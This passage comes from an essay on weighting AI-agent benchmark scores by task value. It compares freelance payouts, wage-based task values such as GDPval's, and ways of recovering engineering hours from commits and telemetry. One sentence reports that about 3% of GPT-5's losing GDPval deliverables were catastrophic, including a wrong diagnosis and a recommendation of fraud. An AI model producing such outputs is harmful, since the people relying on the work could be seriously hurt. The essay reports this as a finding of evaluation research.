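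The client's maximum isn't always the benefit either. If there is a cheaper way to get the same result, few clients will pay more than it costs. A company might gain $1,000 from a translated brochure, but if an AI tool produces an acceptable translation for $1, the most it will pay a freelancer could fall to a few dollars. Weighting by a payout agreed after that point would make the translation look nearly worthless. (The RLI has a price index, "autoflation", for how far agents lower the cost of its projects.)

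Upwork's data suggest that competition on price has become stronger. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Together, freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and client ratings became about 7.8% less predictive of who was hired. The posted hourly rate became more predictive, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. A client who hires a cheaper freelancer for equally good work gets the same benefit, but a benchmark built from the new contract would give that work less weight.

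Prices can also fall while demand is growing. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while the average income per contract fell 13%. The most likely reasons are that more freelancers began to offer this work or that the typical job got smaller, and neither would mean that clients valued the results less.

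OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Some of the increase in budgets may just be payment for extra labour, so budgets alone don't show that the work has become more valuable.

### The case for payouts

The big advantage of payouts over most other money weights is that somebody paid them. A client who offers too much or a freelancer who asks too little loses money, while an expert who estimates a price for a benchmark loses nothing by being wrong. Scale AI gives a related reason for building the RLI on freelance work: each project comes with a clear brief, a price and a deliverable, so nobody has to invent them.

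Estimated prices are also harder to check. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* introduces a benchmark of over 1,100 programming tasks with estimated prices. It reports an average price of around $306 and a total of roughly $1.6 million, but 1,100 tasks at $306 would come to only about $340,000. If the prices came from real contracts, an outsider could in principle check the payments to see which figure was wrong.

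A payout also reflects things that hours don't, such as how rare a skill is. When few people can do a job, the client has to pay more per hour. Payouts are therefore better than hours for combining different kinds of work, as long as the prices come from the same market at about the same time. The RLI doesn't fully meet this condition, because the projects that Mazeika and colleagues could date were mostly up to five years old, and they didn't adjust for inflation.

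The argument applies more to SWE-Lancer than to the RLI, because some of the RLI's prices are estimates. In both cases, it supports the fairly modest claim that a payout is good evidence of what it took to get a person to do a job in a particular market.

### How freelance jobs differ from engineering at a lab

A lab pays its engineers for their time, so the same salary covers a ticket that turns out to be useless and one that saves a training run, and no one negotiates a price for either. Dividing the salary among the tickets would give their labor costs. To estimate something like a payout, the lab would have to ask what an outsider would charge for each ticket, and an outsider would first need weeks to learn the codebase.

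Freelance work also differs from engineering work at an AI lab. Mazeika and colleagues excluded open-ended contractor roles and any work that requires a team or contact with the client. They also excluded testing of clients' live services, work whose quality takes time to show, and work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web-based viewer, such as back-end development. An engineer who maintains a lab's training cluster might do all of these kinds of work in a normal week. SWE-Lancer is closer to lab engineering because its coding tasks involve changes to a large existing codebase, but it is still limited to jobs that Expensify could describe to strangers.

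Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, so the automation rate probably understates the share of freelance work that agents can do. RLI also includes only projects that a human successfully completed, whereas much of a researcher's time goes into experiments that don't work out. Those experiments would have no payout to use as a weight, although a negative result can save a lab from an expensive mistake.

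Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, which is salaried, though Epoch is not a lab. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the agents had to gather the context themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average, far above their 17.9% and 20.8% on the RLI. Much of that gap may come from the scoring, because the 65% is the share of a rubric that the agents satisfied, while an RLI project counts only if a client would accept the whole project. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

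## What do wage-based estimates of task value measure?

Employees aren't paid per task, so weighting their tasks by money requires estimating a value for each one. The simplest estimate is the hours a task takes multiplied by an hourly wage. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, the best-known benchmark that uses this estimate.

### From GDP to a task's dollar value

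OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each, it looked for the five predominantly digital occupations with the highest total pay, which is roughly the number of workers times their average pay. A large occupation can therefore outrank a better-paid one. For example, customer service representatives, at $124 billion in total pay, rank above financial analysts, at $40 billion. The list has 44 occupations rather than 45 because retail trade has only four.

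*GDPval* classed an occupation as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its tasks by weight. The language model GPT-4o labelled each task as digital or not, using the task lists in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Registered nurses and police supervisors both qualified, which suggests that the labels were generous.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks per occupation from their own work, and reviewers checked each task at least three times. Five tasks per occupation are public, and the published scores come from these 220 tasks.

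Because every occupation has the same number of tasks, the mix of tasks follows neither GDP nor pay:

| Sector | Share of US GDP | Share of the 44 occupations' pay | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 13.8% | 2% | 11% |
| Government | 11.3% | 4% | 11% |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | 7% | 11% |
| Professional and technical services | 8.1% | 25% | 11% |
| Health care | 7.6% | 20% | 11% |
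| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | 14% | 11% |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | 19% | 9% |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | 9% | 11% |
| Information | 5.4% | 1% | 11% |

Real estate is the largest sector by GDP, but the occupations chosen from it earn very little of the total pay, since much of the sector's output is rent. Retail looks large mostly because OpenAI assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it. This rule placed general and operations managers, who work in every industry and together earn $477 billion, in retail.

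Finally, OpenAI calculated each task's dollar value by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. The expert who wrote the task reported how long it takes in practice, and other members of the occupation checked the figure and corrected errors. Brand and Burnham describe the times as coming from experts who completed the tasks, but OpenAI's paper calls them self-reported, so they are weaker evidence than METR's timed attempts.

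*GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a page by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, shows one of the public tasks. An audio technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plan for five musicians, with icons for the microphones, amplifiers and monitors and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The task is in the set because the information sector contributes 5.4% of GDP and audio and video technicians are among its five digital occupations with the highest total pay, at $4.3 billion. If the plan took three hours and the median wage were $27 an hour (both numbers are invented), the task's value would be $81, whether the band used the plan at forty venues or cancelled the tour.

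The longest task in the full set took 605 hours, and the most valuable one is worth $32,028.70. Dividing the value by the hours gives exactly $52.94 an hour, so these are probably the same task, valued as about 15 weeks of full-time work at one occupation's median wage.

Even the averages are a bit uncertain. The paper's summary of the public tasks gives the 9.5 hours and $398 mentioned earlier, while its cost analysis gives 404 minutes (6.7 hours) and $361 for the same 220 tasks. These figures imply average wages of $42 and $54 an hour.

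### An unweighted win rate

GDPval's headline result counts every task equally and doesn't use the dollar values. Experts from the relevant occupation compare a model's deliverable with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether the model's is better, as good or worse. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the model wins, and OpenAI often adds the ties. A score of 85% therefore doesn't mean that a model can do tasks worth 85% of the benchmark's total dollar value, let alone 85% of the work behind GDP.

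In the October 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6% wins or ties. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0% and GPT-4o's was 12.5%. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, had 50% wins and 21% ties, so it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro by ten points on wins alone and by three with ties included.

The latest official GDPval figures are from April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists wins or ties of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presented results on other tests of professional work and left GDPval out of its tables. With scores this high, GDPval may no longer have been a useful way to show progress.

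Artificial Analysis still runs the public tasks, but it compares models' deliverables with each other and converts the results into Elo ratings. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1830. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5 should win about 55% of comparisons between the two, and their margins of error overlap. On an earlier version of the evaluation, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) nevertheless puts Astra six points above Sol on the company's overall index. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have done less work on each deliverable.

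An Elo rating has no pass mark, so it can't be converted into a share of tasks, hours or dollars. A win rate has one, but it is a poor measure of completed work because a deliverable can lose and still be good enough. When OpenAI had other experts rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". GPT-5's win rate was 39%, and 29% of the remaining 61% is about 18%, so more than 80% of its work may have been usable. Few choices of weight would change a score as much as counting usable work instead of wins.

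Roughly 3% of the losing deliverables were catastrophic, such as those that gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. These would receive zero in a value-weighted score, the same as a harmless failure, although the damage could far exceed the wage cost of the task.

### What the wage adds to the hours

Suppose someone did weight GDPval's results by its dollar values. Within an occupation, each task's value is its hours times the same wage, and the wage cancels when the formula divides by the total weight. The value-weighted score for that occupation is therefore identical to the time-weighted one. Across occupations, the overall score is

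value-weighted score = s₁T₁ + s₂T₂ + … + sₖTₖ

where T is the agent's time-weighted score in an occupation and s is that occupation's share of the total dollars. Wages affect only the shares.

A benchmark might contain 100 hours of legal work paid at $70 an hour and 100 hours of clerical work paid at $20. An agent that completes 30% of the legal hours and 80% of the clerical hours has a time-weighted score of 55%. Its value-weighted score is only 41%, because the legal work accounts for $7,000 of the $9,000 in total wages.

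Weighting by an occupation's median wage doesn't change the relative weights of an engineering team's tickets, because they all belong to one occupation. In the first section's example, the engineers' rates differed, and weighting by actual labor costs raised the agent's score from 20% to 50%. Using the occupational median instead would return the score to 20%, since the median ignores who did the work.

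A wage-based estimate also can't distinguish vital work from pointless work. At $60 an hour, an eight-hour report that nobody reads would be valued at $480, eight times as much as the one-hour server fix that saved $5,000.

Economists can treat wages as a measure of value because a profit-seeking employer keeps adding hours of work until another hour is worth only about what it costs. In a competitive market, the wage should therefore be close to the value of the last hour. When government services are not sold, national accountants use a related shortcut and value them largely at cost.

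But this argument applies to a job's hours in general, not to particular tasks. The five tickets took 40 hours and were worth $10,000 to the team. At $100 an hour they cost $4,000, so hiring the engineers was worthwhile, as the argument predicts. But the return per hour ranged from $125 on the data pipeline to $5,000 on the server setting. Wages times hours may give a reasonable lower bound on the value of a team's work over a year and still be almost useless for ranking the tickets within it.

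The OpenAI team also acknowledges that median wages probably understate the market cost of its experts, whom it recruited for their experience. This wouldn't affect the relative weights of tasks if the gap were proportionally the same in every occupation, but it surely varies. One of the legal experts had been a partner at several of the largest US law firms, and such a lawyer probably earns several times the profession's median wage, while an experienced order clerk is unlikely to earn that much more than the median clerk. Legal tasks therefore probably get too little weight compared with clerical ones.

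The formula's two inputs also don't match, because the hours come from experts and the wage comes from typical workers. Suppose an expert can do a job in four hours at $100 an hour, for a total of $400, and a typical worker can do it in seven hours at $50 an hour, for a total of $350. The formula multiplies the expert's four hours by the typical worker's $50 and gets $200, which is less than either worker would cost.

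### Weighting by occupation

An evaluator could also use wage statistics to weight whole occupations, giving each a weight equal to its total pay and dividing that weight among its tasks. With GDPval's figures, a task for general and operations managers would count 265 times as much as one for concierges, who earn $1.8 billion in total. The five public tasks for these managers would make up about 16% of the score, so changing the result on one of them would move the score by more than three points, compared with less than half a point without weighting.

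To divide an occupation's weight among its tasks, an evaluator needs to know how much of the job each task represents. O\*NET has ratings of how frequent, important and relevant each task is. OpenAI scaled each rating by its maximum and averaged the three, then divided each task's average by the sum of the averages for the occupation to get the task's share. It used these shares to decide which occupations were digital, but didn't apply them to models' scores.

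Shares of this kind are a poor substitute for hours. On O\*NET's seven-point frequency scale, 5 means daily and 1 means yearly or less. If a daily task and a yearly task both have an importance of 4 out of 5 and a relevance of 90 out of 100, the daily one gets (5/7 + 0.8 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.80 and the yearly one gets 0.61. Someone might do the daily task 250 times as often, but it would have only about 1.3 times the weight. The public GDPval tasks also cover only 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks, so much of the weight would belong to work that the benchmark doesn't test.

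Total pay also overstates the value of the tested tasks when a benchmark covers only part of a job. Registered nurses together earn $323 billion, much of it for looking after patients in person. GDPval can test only the work nurses do on a computer, so assigning that work the full $323 billion would wrongly include the pay for in-person care.

Occupational statistics are more useful for finding what a collection of benchmarks leaves out. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) examined 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to O\*NET categories for fields of work and skills, and human annotators agreed with about 90% of the matches they checked. For each field, the paper compared the number of benchmark examples with employment and with total earnings, calculated as each occupation's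 median salary times its number of workers.

Benchmark examples were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management work is an estimated 88% digital but had only 1.4% of the examples. Legal work is an estimated 70% digital and had 0.3%, or about 60 of 19,179 examples. An evaluator could give the legal examples more weight, but 60 are probably too few to represent a whole profession.

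For skills, Wang and colleagues multiplied each occupation's employment and salary by O\*NET's importance rating for the activity. They caution that this shows roughly how important a skill is across the labour market, not how many people use it. Benchmarks concentrated on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment on this measure, and contained very little interaction with other people.

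GDPval had the broadest coverage of the 43. Its public tasks covered 48% of the fields and 59% of the skills, compared with 9% and 12% for SWE-Lancer's coding tasks. However, a field or skill counts as covered if it has even one task, so these figures don't show that GDPval has the right amount of each kind of work.

Wang and colleagues think benchmark designers favour programming because its tasks are easy to specify and check. They also recognize that better software engineering could speed up work in other fields, so computing's share of employment could understate its importance. The concentration on programming is partly an advantage for someone interested in AI development. Of GDPval's 1,320 tasks, 30 are for software developers.

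In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it "a mistake" to choose domains by their share of GDP or by O\*NET's categories. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors where the most capable models give a high return, not from the economy as a whole. Their benchmark covers eleven such domains, including chip design, software engineering, alignment and recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI). It leaves out government and real estate, which account for 23% of GDPval's tasks but only 6% of the pay in GDPval's occupations.

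GDPx is closer to a lab's work than GDPval is, and much harder, since the best model scored 12% when GDPx launched in November 2026. Choosing domains by expected return also comes closer to measuring benefit than counting wages does. But the return is a forecast, and what AI will earn in materials science can't be looked up the way a wage can.

The choice of domains can also affect which model looks best. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. An evaluator who gave software engineering most of the weight might well prefer another model.

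Neither approach would help much with a lab's own tickets. In occupational statistics, all five tickets in our example would fall under software developers, and most would fall under the same few O\*NET tasks. A lab would need its own, finer list of tasks, like the one Epoch AI drew up for AI research, and a record of the hours spent on each task.

### Why a high score doesn't mean an automated job

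Brand and Burnham compared GDPval with the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval (whose tasks took humans about 7 hours on average), 30% on APEX-Agents (about 2 hours) and 4% on the Remote Labor Index (about 29 hours). Agents did much better on the seven-hour tasks than on the two-hour ones, although the comparison is rough because the benchmarks grade work differently.

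Some of that difference probably comes from how much the agent has to find out for itself. GDPval supplies only the files that a task needs, while APEX-Agents puts them among duplicates, half-finished work and documents from other projects. APEX-Agents also revised tasks to make them harder for models, so the clutter may not be the main reason.

OpenAI used an earlier version of GDPval to test how missing context affects performance. It cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average by removing details such as where to find data in the reference files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

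This is the main reason Brand and Burnham think high scores on all three benchmarks wouldn't mean that AI had automated whole jobs. The tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, and the agent doesn't need to know a company's policies or strategy. Brand and Burnham expect that if agents did such tasks reliably, people would spend less time carrying them out and more time planning, delegating and checking the agents' work, much as programmers already do. Hong's trial on Epoch's own work, in which no model met the standard for an employee, fits this view.

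OpenAI makes a similar point with a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right response. GDPval's version of the job would start with the request for the brief, so its dollar value would cover only the hours after that. Similarly, suppose an engineer paid $60 an hour spends two eight-hour days finding out why a training run has slowed down and one hour fixing it. A self-contained prompt would state the cause, so the task would be valued at $60, while the whole job cost $1,020.

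## Can the hours an engineer spent be recovered from project records?

Hour weights and wage-based values both require a number of hours for every item. Benchmark builders get it by timing people or asking experts, which would be slow and expensive for the thousands of tickets an engineering team has already closed. Using the team's existing records would probably cost less. The issue tracker, the version control system (which stores every change to the code) and the code review tool all log times automatically, but they mostly record when something happened rather than how long anyone worked on it.

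### One ticket's timestamps

Ticket D in our example, the missing tests, took an engineer four hours. Its records might look like this, where a commit is a set of changes that the engineer saves to version control:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | A colleague opens the ticket |
| Tuesday 11:00 | The team lead assigns it |
| Wednesday 10:40 and 11:10 | The engineer makes two commits |
| Wednesday 14:20 and 14:50 | The engineer makes two more and requests a review |
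| Thursday 15:00 | The reviewer leaves comments |
| Friday 10:30 | The engineer commits corrections |
| Friday 11:00 | The engineer merges the change into the main codebase |

The engineer actually worked for four hours, from 9:30 to 11:10 and 13:00 to 14:50 on Wednesday and from 10:00 to 10:30 on Friday. The first session included 20 minutes at a whiteboard with a colleague. The records don't include any of the three starting times.

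The records give 98 hours from opening to merging, 72 from assignment to merging, and about 48 from the first commit to merging. Counting only the hours between nine and five reduces the last figure to about 16, which is still four times too long.

Elapsed time is a poor weight because waiting has little to do with the size of a change. Ticket A, the one-hour link repair, could easily wait as long for a reviewer as a larger change. If all five tickets took 98 hours from opening to merging, the agent's score weighted by elapsed time would return to 80%, the same as counting tickets.

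Even measures with similar names can differ a lot. According to *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), most research on code review uses the whole time from publishing a change to merging or abandoning it, whereas Meta counts only the time when the change is under review or waiting for review. For ticket D, the whole period is about 44 hours, and Meta's measure would be about 25. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that studies measure time so differently that readers can usually compare only the direction of their results, not the size.

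Commit times are better evidence of when people work. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018) found a correlation of 0.74 between developers' commits and their chat messages at one company, and the working day inferred from the commits began only 15 minutes after the one inferred from the chats. But according to the same paper, a timestamp can't show how much time went into a commit.

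### Grouping commits into sessions

A common way to estimate working time from commits is to group each engineer's commits into sessions. If the gap between two consecutive commits is shorter than a chosen limit, the engineer is assumed to have worked throughout it. A longer gap starts a new session. Each session lasts from its first commit to its last, plus a fixed allowance for the work that led up to the first one.

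DX's *GitHub Pull Request Time Estimation Algorithm* describes this method for pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). The command-line tool *git-time* estimates hours for a whole repository, with a default limit of 90 minutes and an allowance of 25 minutes.

On ticket D, those settings produce three sessions. The two on Wednesday each contain two commits half an hour apart and count for 55 minutes. Friday's single commit counts for 25, so the total is 2 hours 15 minutes. A four-hour limit would join Wednesday's sessions, counting lunch as work, and bring the total to five hours. Keeping the 90-minute limit but using a 60-minute allowance would give exactly four hours, but nobody could have chosen that allowance from the commits alone.

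The limit also affects estimates for real projects. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) used a three-hour limit to estimate the effort behind a research project built with coding agents. The project's 373 commits fell into 52 sessions totalling 137 hours, spread over 29 days. A two-hour limit gives 106 hours and a four-hour limit gives 162, over 50% more, although the paper calls the estimate insensitive to the exact limit. Applying *git-time*'s allowance to each of the 52 sessions would add 22 hours.

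Sessions can't be used to estimate hours when a team squashes its commits, combining all the commits for a change into one. Ticket D would then have a single commit and count for 25 minutes, and so would the 32-hour pipeline move if the evaluator applied the method to each ticket separately. All five tickets would have equal weight, and the agent would again score 80%.

*The standard coder* (2019) replaces the fixed limit with a statistical model of each developer's habits. The model estimates how likely the developer was to be coding during each gap, allowing for weekends and usual working hours. It also treats a run of commits minutes apart as a sign of uninterrupted work. This should handle a lunch break better than a four-hour limit, but it can't restore the commits that squashing removed.

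### Calibrating commits with a survey

Commits can also measure effort over longer periods, if someone first finds out how much work they represent. For *Development Effort Estimation in Free/Open Source Software* (2022), Robles, Capiluppi and colleagues emailed about 6,700 contributors to six large open-source projects to ask whether they worked on the project full-time, and got 1,028 responses.

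For each project, Robles and colleagues then chose a threshold number of commits in six months to separate full-time developers from the rest. They picked the threshold at which the number of full-timers it missed was closest to the number of part-timers it wrongly included. In their model, anyone at or above the threshold contributes six person-months, and anyone below it contributes in proportion, so a developer with half the threshold number of commits contributes three.

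The thresholds ranged from 12 commits in OpenStack, a cloud computing platform, to 36 or 37 in MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, so a full-time developer at the threshold would spend about 87 hours per commit in OpenStack and under 30 in MediaWiki. Review customs may explain part of this difference, since OpenStack's process leads to few, large commits. Giving a commit the same weight in both projects would be a mistake.

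The method seems reasonable for whole projects, although the evidence is thin. It gives an estimate of about 440 full-time-equivalent developers for OpenStack in late 2013. Members of the project said this sounded plausible, but the OpenStack Foundation estimated only that more than 250 people worked on it professionally. Open-source projects rarely keep timesheets, so there was no true total to compare with the estimate of 440.

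The errors can be large for individuals. A full-time OpenStack developer who makes six commits in six months is credited with three months of work. Robles and colleagues argue that such errors mostly cancel out across a project. When the estimates are used as weights, the errors cancel out only if they are unrelated to whether the agent completes the item. Even then, a few badly wrong weights on large items could change the score.

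### Telemetry from editors and other tools

Large companies can observe the work more directly. *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*, by Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, describes Google's InSession system, which combines logs from dozens of tools, including code editing and review tools, email and calendars. It groups events into a session if they happen on the same day and within 10 minutes of each other, and don't belong to different tasks. Only the developer's own actions count, so a build running in the background doesn't extend a session.

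To check the system, 25 engineers kept a diary for a day. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement between the logs and the diaries was 0.81 for reviewing, 0.69 for coding and only 0.45 for development activity of all kinds. This score is usually defined as twice the share of agreement minus one, which would mean the logs and diaries agreed roughly 85% of the time about coding and 73% of the time about development.

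Some of the errors were in the diaries, because engineers forgot to write things down. Others came from multitasking, unrecorded meetings and tools that InSession didn't cover. Coverage can make a big difference. After Google began logging engineers' switches to and from the review tool, measurable review activity rose by about two hours a week per engineer. The validation also compared kinds of activity, not tickets, so it doesn't show how accurately the logs would divide an engineer's day among five tickets.

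Meta's diff authoring time comes much closer to an hour weight. *What's DAT?* (Beller, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the active time an engineer spends on a diff, Meta's equivalent of a pull request. Software on the engineer's computer records which application is in front and whether the engineer is using it, and a plugin in the code editor records the commits.

The algorithm assigns each stretch of editing to the next commit, since that commit will contain whatever the engineer has just written. Version control lists the commits in each diff, so adding up their stretches gives the diff's authoring time. Another rule adds work done in other approved coding tools within a few minutes before a matched stretch. Only one application can be in the foreground at a time, so no minute counts towards two diffs.

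To validate the algorithm, researchers recorded engineers' screens during work on about 20 diffs, chosen at random to cover different sizes, languages and roles. They then compared the recordings with the algorithm's measurements second by second. The average accuracy was over 90%, which Beller and colleagues describe as within 5% of the true time in either direction. On some diffs where the algorithm and the human annotators disagreed, a second look at the video showed that the algorithm was right. In a survey about 968 other diffs, engineers' estimates were slightly higher than the measured times.

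This is the strongest evidence here that records can yield usable hours for single items, though the sample is only 20 diffs. The method requires telemetry that most teams don't have, and it can't cover tickets a team closed before installing that telemetry. Beller and colleagues also say that Meta doesn't allow the method's use in performance reviews. This probably helps accuracy, because engineers have less reason to look busy.

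A team without telemetry could ask a language model to estimate the hours from each ticket's text. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) tested this on 1,000 open-source tickets with tracked times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only each ticket's title and description, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the tracked times. The estimates were too high for short tickets and too low for long ones, which would distort the weights by making them too similar. If a model estimated our five tickets at 2, 2, 3, 4 and 16 hours, the agent's time-weighted score would be 41% instead of 20%.

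### Work that the records miss

Diff authoring time is a lower bound, because it omits work away from the computer. On ticket D, it would miss the 20 minutes at the whiteboard and come to at most 3 hours 40 minutes. That loss is small for a set of tests, but it can be larger for design work, which can consist mostly of reading and talking. The measure can also be far too low for an engineer who writes code in an unsupported editor and pastes it in.

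Failed experiments are harder to account for. Suppose a researcher tries five changes to a training recipe over ten working days, keeps the first four on private branches because they don't help, and submits only the fifth. Diff authoring time omits editing that never becomes part of a diff, so the ticket might be credited with only one day. Crediting all ten would also be questionable if the evaluation tells the agent which change to make, because the agent then skips the search and should arguably get credit for only the one day.

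Training runs create long gaps between commits. If an engineer starts a three-hour run and commits again when it finishes, a four-hour limit on gaps counts the wait as work, even if the engineer spent it on another ticket. A 90-minute limit excludes the wait, including any time the engineer spent watching the run.

Parallel work can make the total too high. Suppose an engineer commits to ticket C at 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00 and to ticket D at 10:30 and 11:30. Grouping each ticket's commits separately gives two hours for C and one for D, before any allowances, although only two hours passed. Meta's measure prevents this by counting no minute twice.

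Commits also don't record the time reviewers spend. Google and Meta both measure review time separately, so an evaluator there could add it to the author's hours. But if a colleague would still have to review the agent's work, the weight should include only the author's time, because the agent hasn't saved the reviewer any.

### When agents write the commits

Bots made almost a quarter of the commits in the OpenStack data, and Robles and colleagues removed them. An AI agent's commits are harder to deal with because a person may have planned, corrected and tested the work. In February 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits at about 4%.

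A ticket that an agent worked on has three durations: how long the agent ran, how long a person spent working with it, and how long a person would have needed without AI. The 137 hours for the Atari project are agent time, since the agents ran around the clock. New tickets stay comparable with old ones only if they are measured by the time a person would have needed without AI, which nobody observes.

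Weighting tickets by the time engineers spent working with AI, rather than without it, can seriously distort a score. Suppose ticket E takes an engineer four hours with an agent instead of 32 without one, while the other four tickets still take eight hours in total. An agent that completes everything except E on its own would score 8 ÷ 12, or 67%, up from 8 ÷ 40, or 20%. The score would rise only because E took less time when an engineer and an agent worked on it together.

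People also find it hard to record this time themselves. In METR's experiment with 57 open-source developers, some said they worked on unrelated tasks while waiting for an agent, which made it hard to say how long each task took.

METR (2026) also tried to recover the hours from 5,305 transcripts of conversations that seven of its technical staff had with Claude Code in January 2026. To estimate how long each person worked with the agent, METR divided the day into 10-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted only once, even if the person was using several agents at the same time.

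To estimate the time needed without AI, METR gave summarized transcripts to the language model GPT-5 and asked how long an experienced engineer who knew the context would take to produce the successful output. The model had to exclude failed attempts, abandoned requests and the work of setting up agents. Its estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of 34 human estimates, and usually higher. The human figures were also estimates of what would have happened without AI, so the comparison tests agreement more than accuracy.

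Errors of that size may be tolerable in an average over a month, but even one can distort a weighted score. If the model estimated twice the actual hours for ticket E and the correct hours for the other four, the agent's score would fall from 20% to 11%.

### Whose hours should count?

Even perfect records show only how long a ticket took the engineer who did it, and another engineer might have needed ten times as long.

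Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested this with five recent issues from one of METR's internal code repositories. They split one issue into two because it described two jobs. The repository's maintainers, who knew the code, had already fixed the issues as part of their normal work. Skilled outside contractors and three AI models then attempted the same issues. Maintainers marked the results as if reviewing a colleague's change. They gave 1 to work they could merge as it stood, 0.75 to work with minor flaws, 0.25 to work that needed small changes before merging, and 0 to work that needed a fundamental rewrite.

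Only four of the six jobs have both a maintainer's and a contractor's time:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's mark | Average mark for o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 | 0 |

Kwa and colleagues summarize this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The range is very uncertain. On issue 8, the contractor's work wasn't ready to merge after 113 minutes, so the full job would have taken longer. The contractor's version of issue 9 differed slightly from the maintainer's. The five-minute times also look rounded, and if the true time for issue 1 was three or seven minutes, the ratio would be 27 or 12.

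The choice between maintainer and contractor time affects a time-weighted score only because the ratio between them varies from issue to issue. Issue 8 took 57% of the maintainers' time on these four issues but 32% of the contractors' time. OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, scores 43% on the four issues unweighted, 25% weighted by maintainer time, and 36% weighted by contractor time.

The two jobs without a contractor's time matter even more. One took a maintainer 235 minutes, over four times as long as the other five combined. An evaluator weighting by contractor hours would have had to guess that job's weight, the largest of the six. With all six jobs included, o1 scores 29% unweighted but 3% when weighted by maintainer time.

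The ratio probably shrinks as jobs get longer, because part of the time spent learning the codebase is fixed. A straight line through the average of the three five-minute jobs and the 20-minute one gives about 70 minutes of orientation plus two minutes of work for each minute a maintainer needs. Four data points are too few to establish this rule, but it would explain the ratios of 14 to 19 on tiny jobs. For the 32-hour pipeline move, it gives a ratio of only about 2.2. Using it to convert all five of our tickets to contractor hours would raise the agent's time-weighted score only from 20% to 24%. The choice between maintainer and contractor hours therefore matters most for queues of very short tickets.

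A good argument for using contractor time is that it predicts agents' success better than maintainer time does. Issue 11 required simple comments in ten files and took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet the three models failed it in all of about 30 attempts. That would be surprising for a five-minute task but not for a 93-minute one. Like the contractors, the models started without knowing the codebase. But contractors often had to look up tools and techniques, while the models knew those and had trouble with the wider context of the code.

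But a weight, unlike a difficulty scale such as the one behind the time horizon, isn't meant to predict success. If a lab wants to know how much of its current engineers' time an agent could free, maintainer time is the right weight. Completing issue 11 would save the lab five minutes, no matter how long a stranger would need. Contractor time would be a better weight if the lab would otherwise have hired an outsider, or if the maintainers had left.

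A team's records will usually mix times from engineers who know the code with times from newcomers. If a new hire had fixed issue 1 in 81 minutes, the tracker would show 81 minutes and give no sign that a colleague could have fixed it in five. An evaluator who wants maintainer time should check how long each engineer had been working on that part of the code. Version control history gives some evidence of this.

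## Are effort estimates and story points reliable enough to serve as weights?

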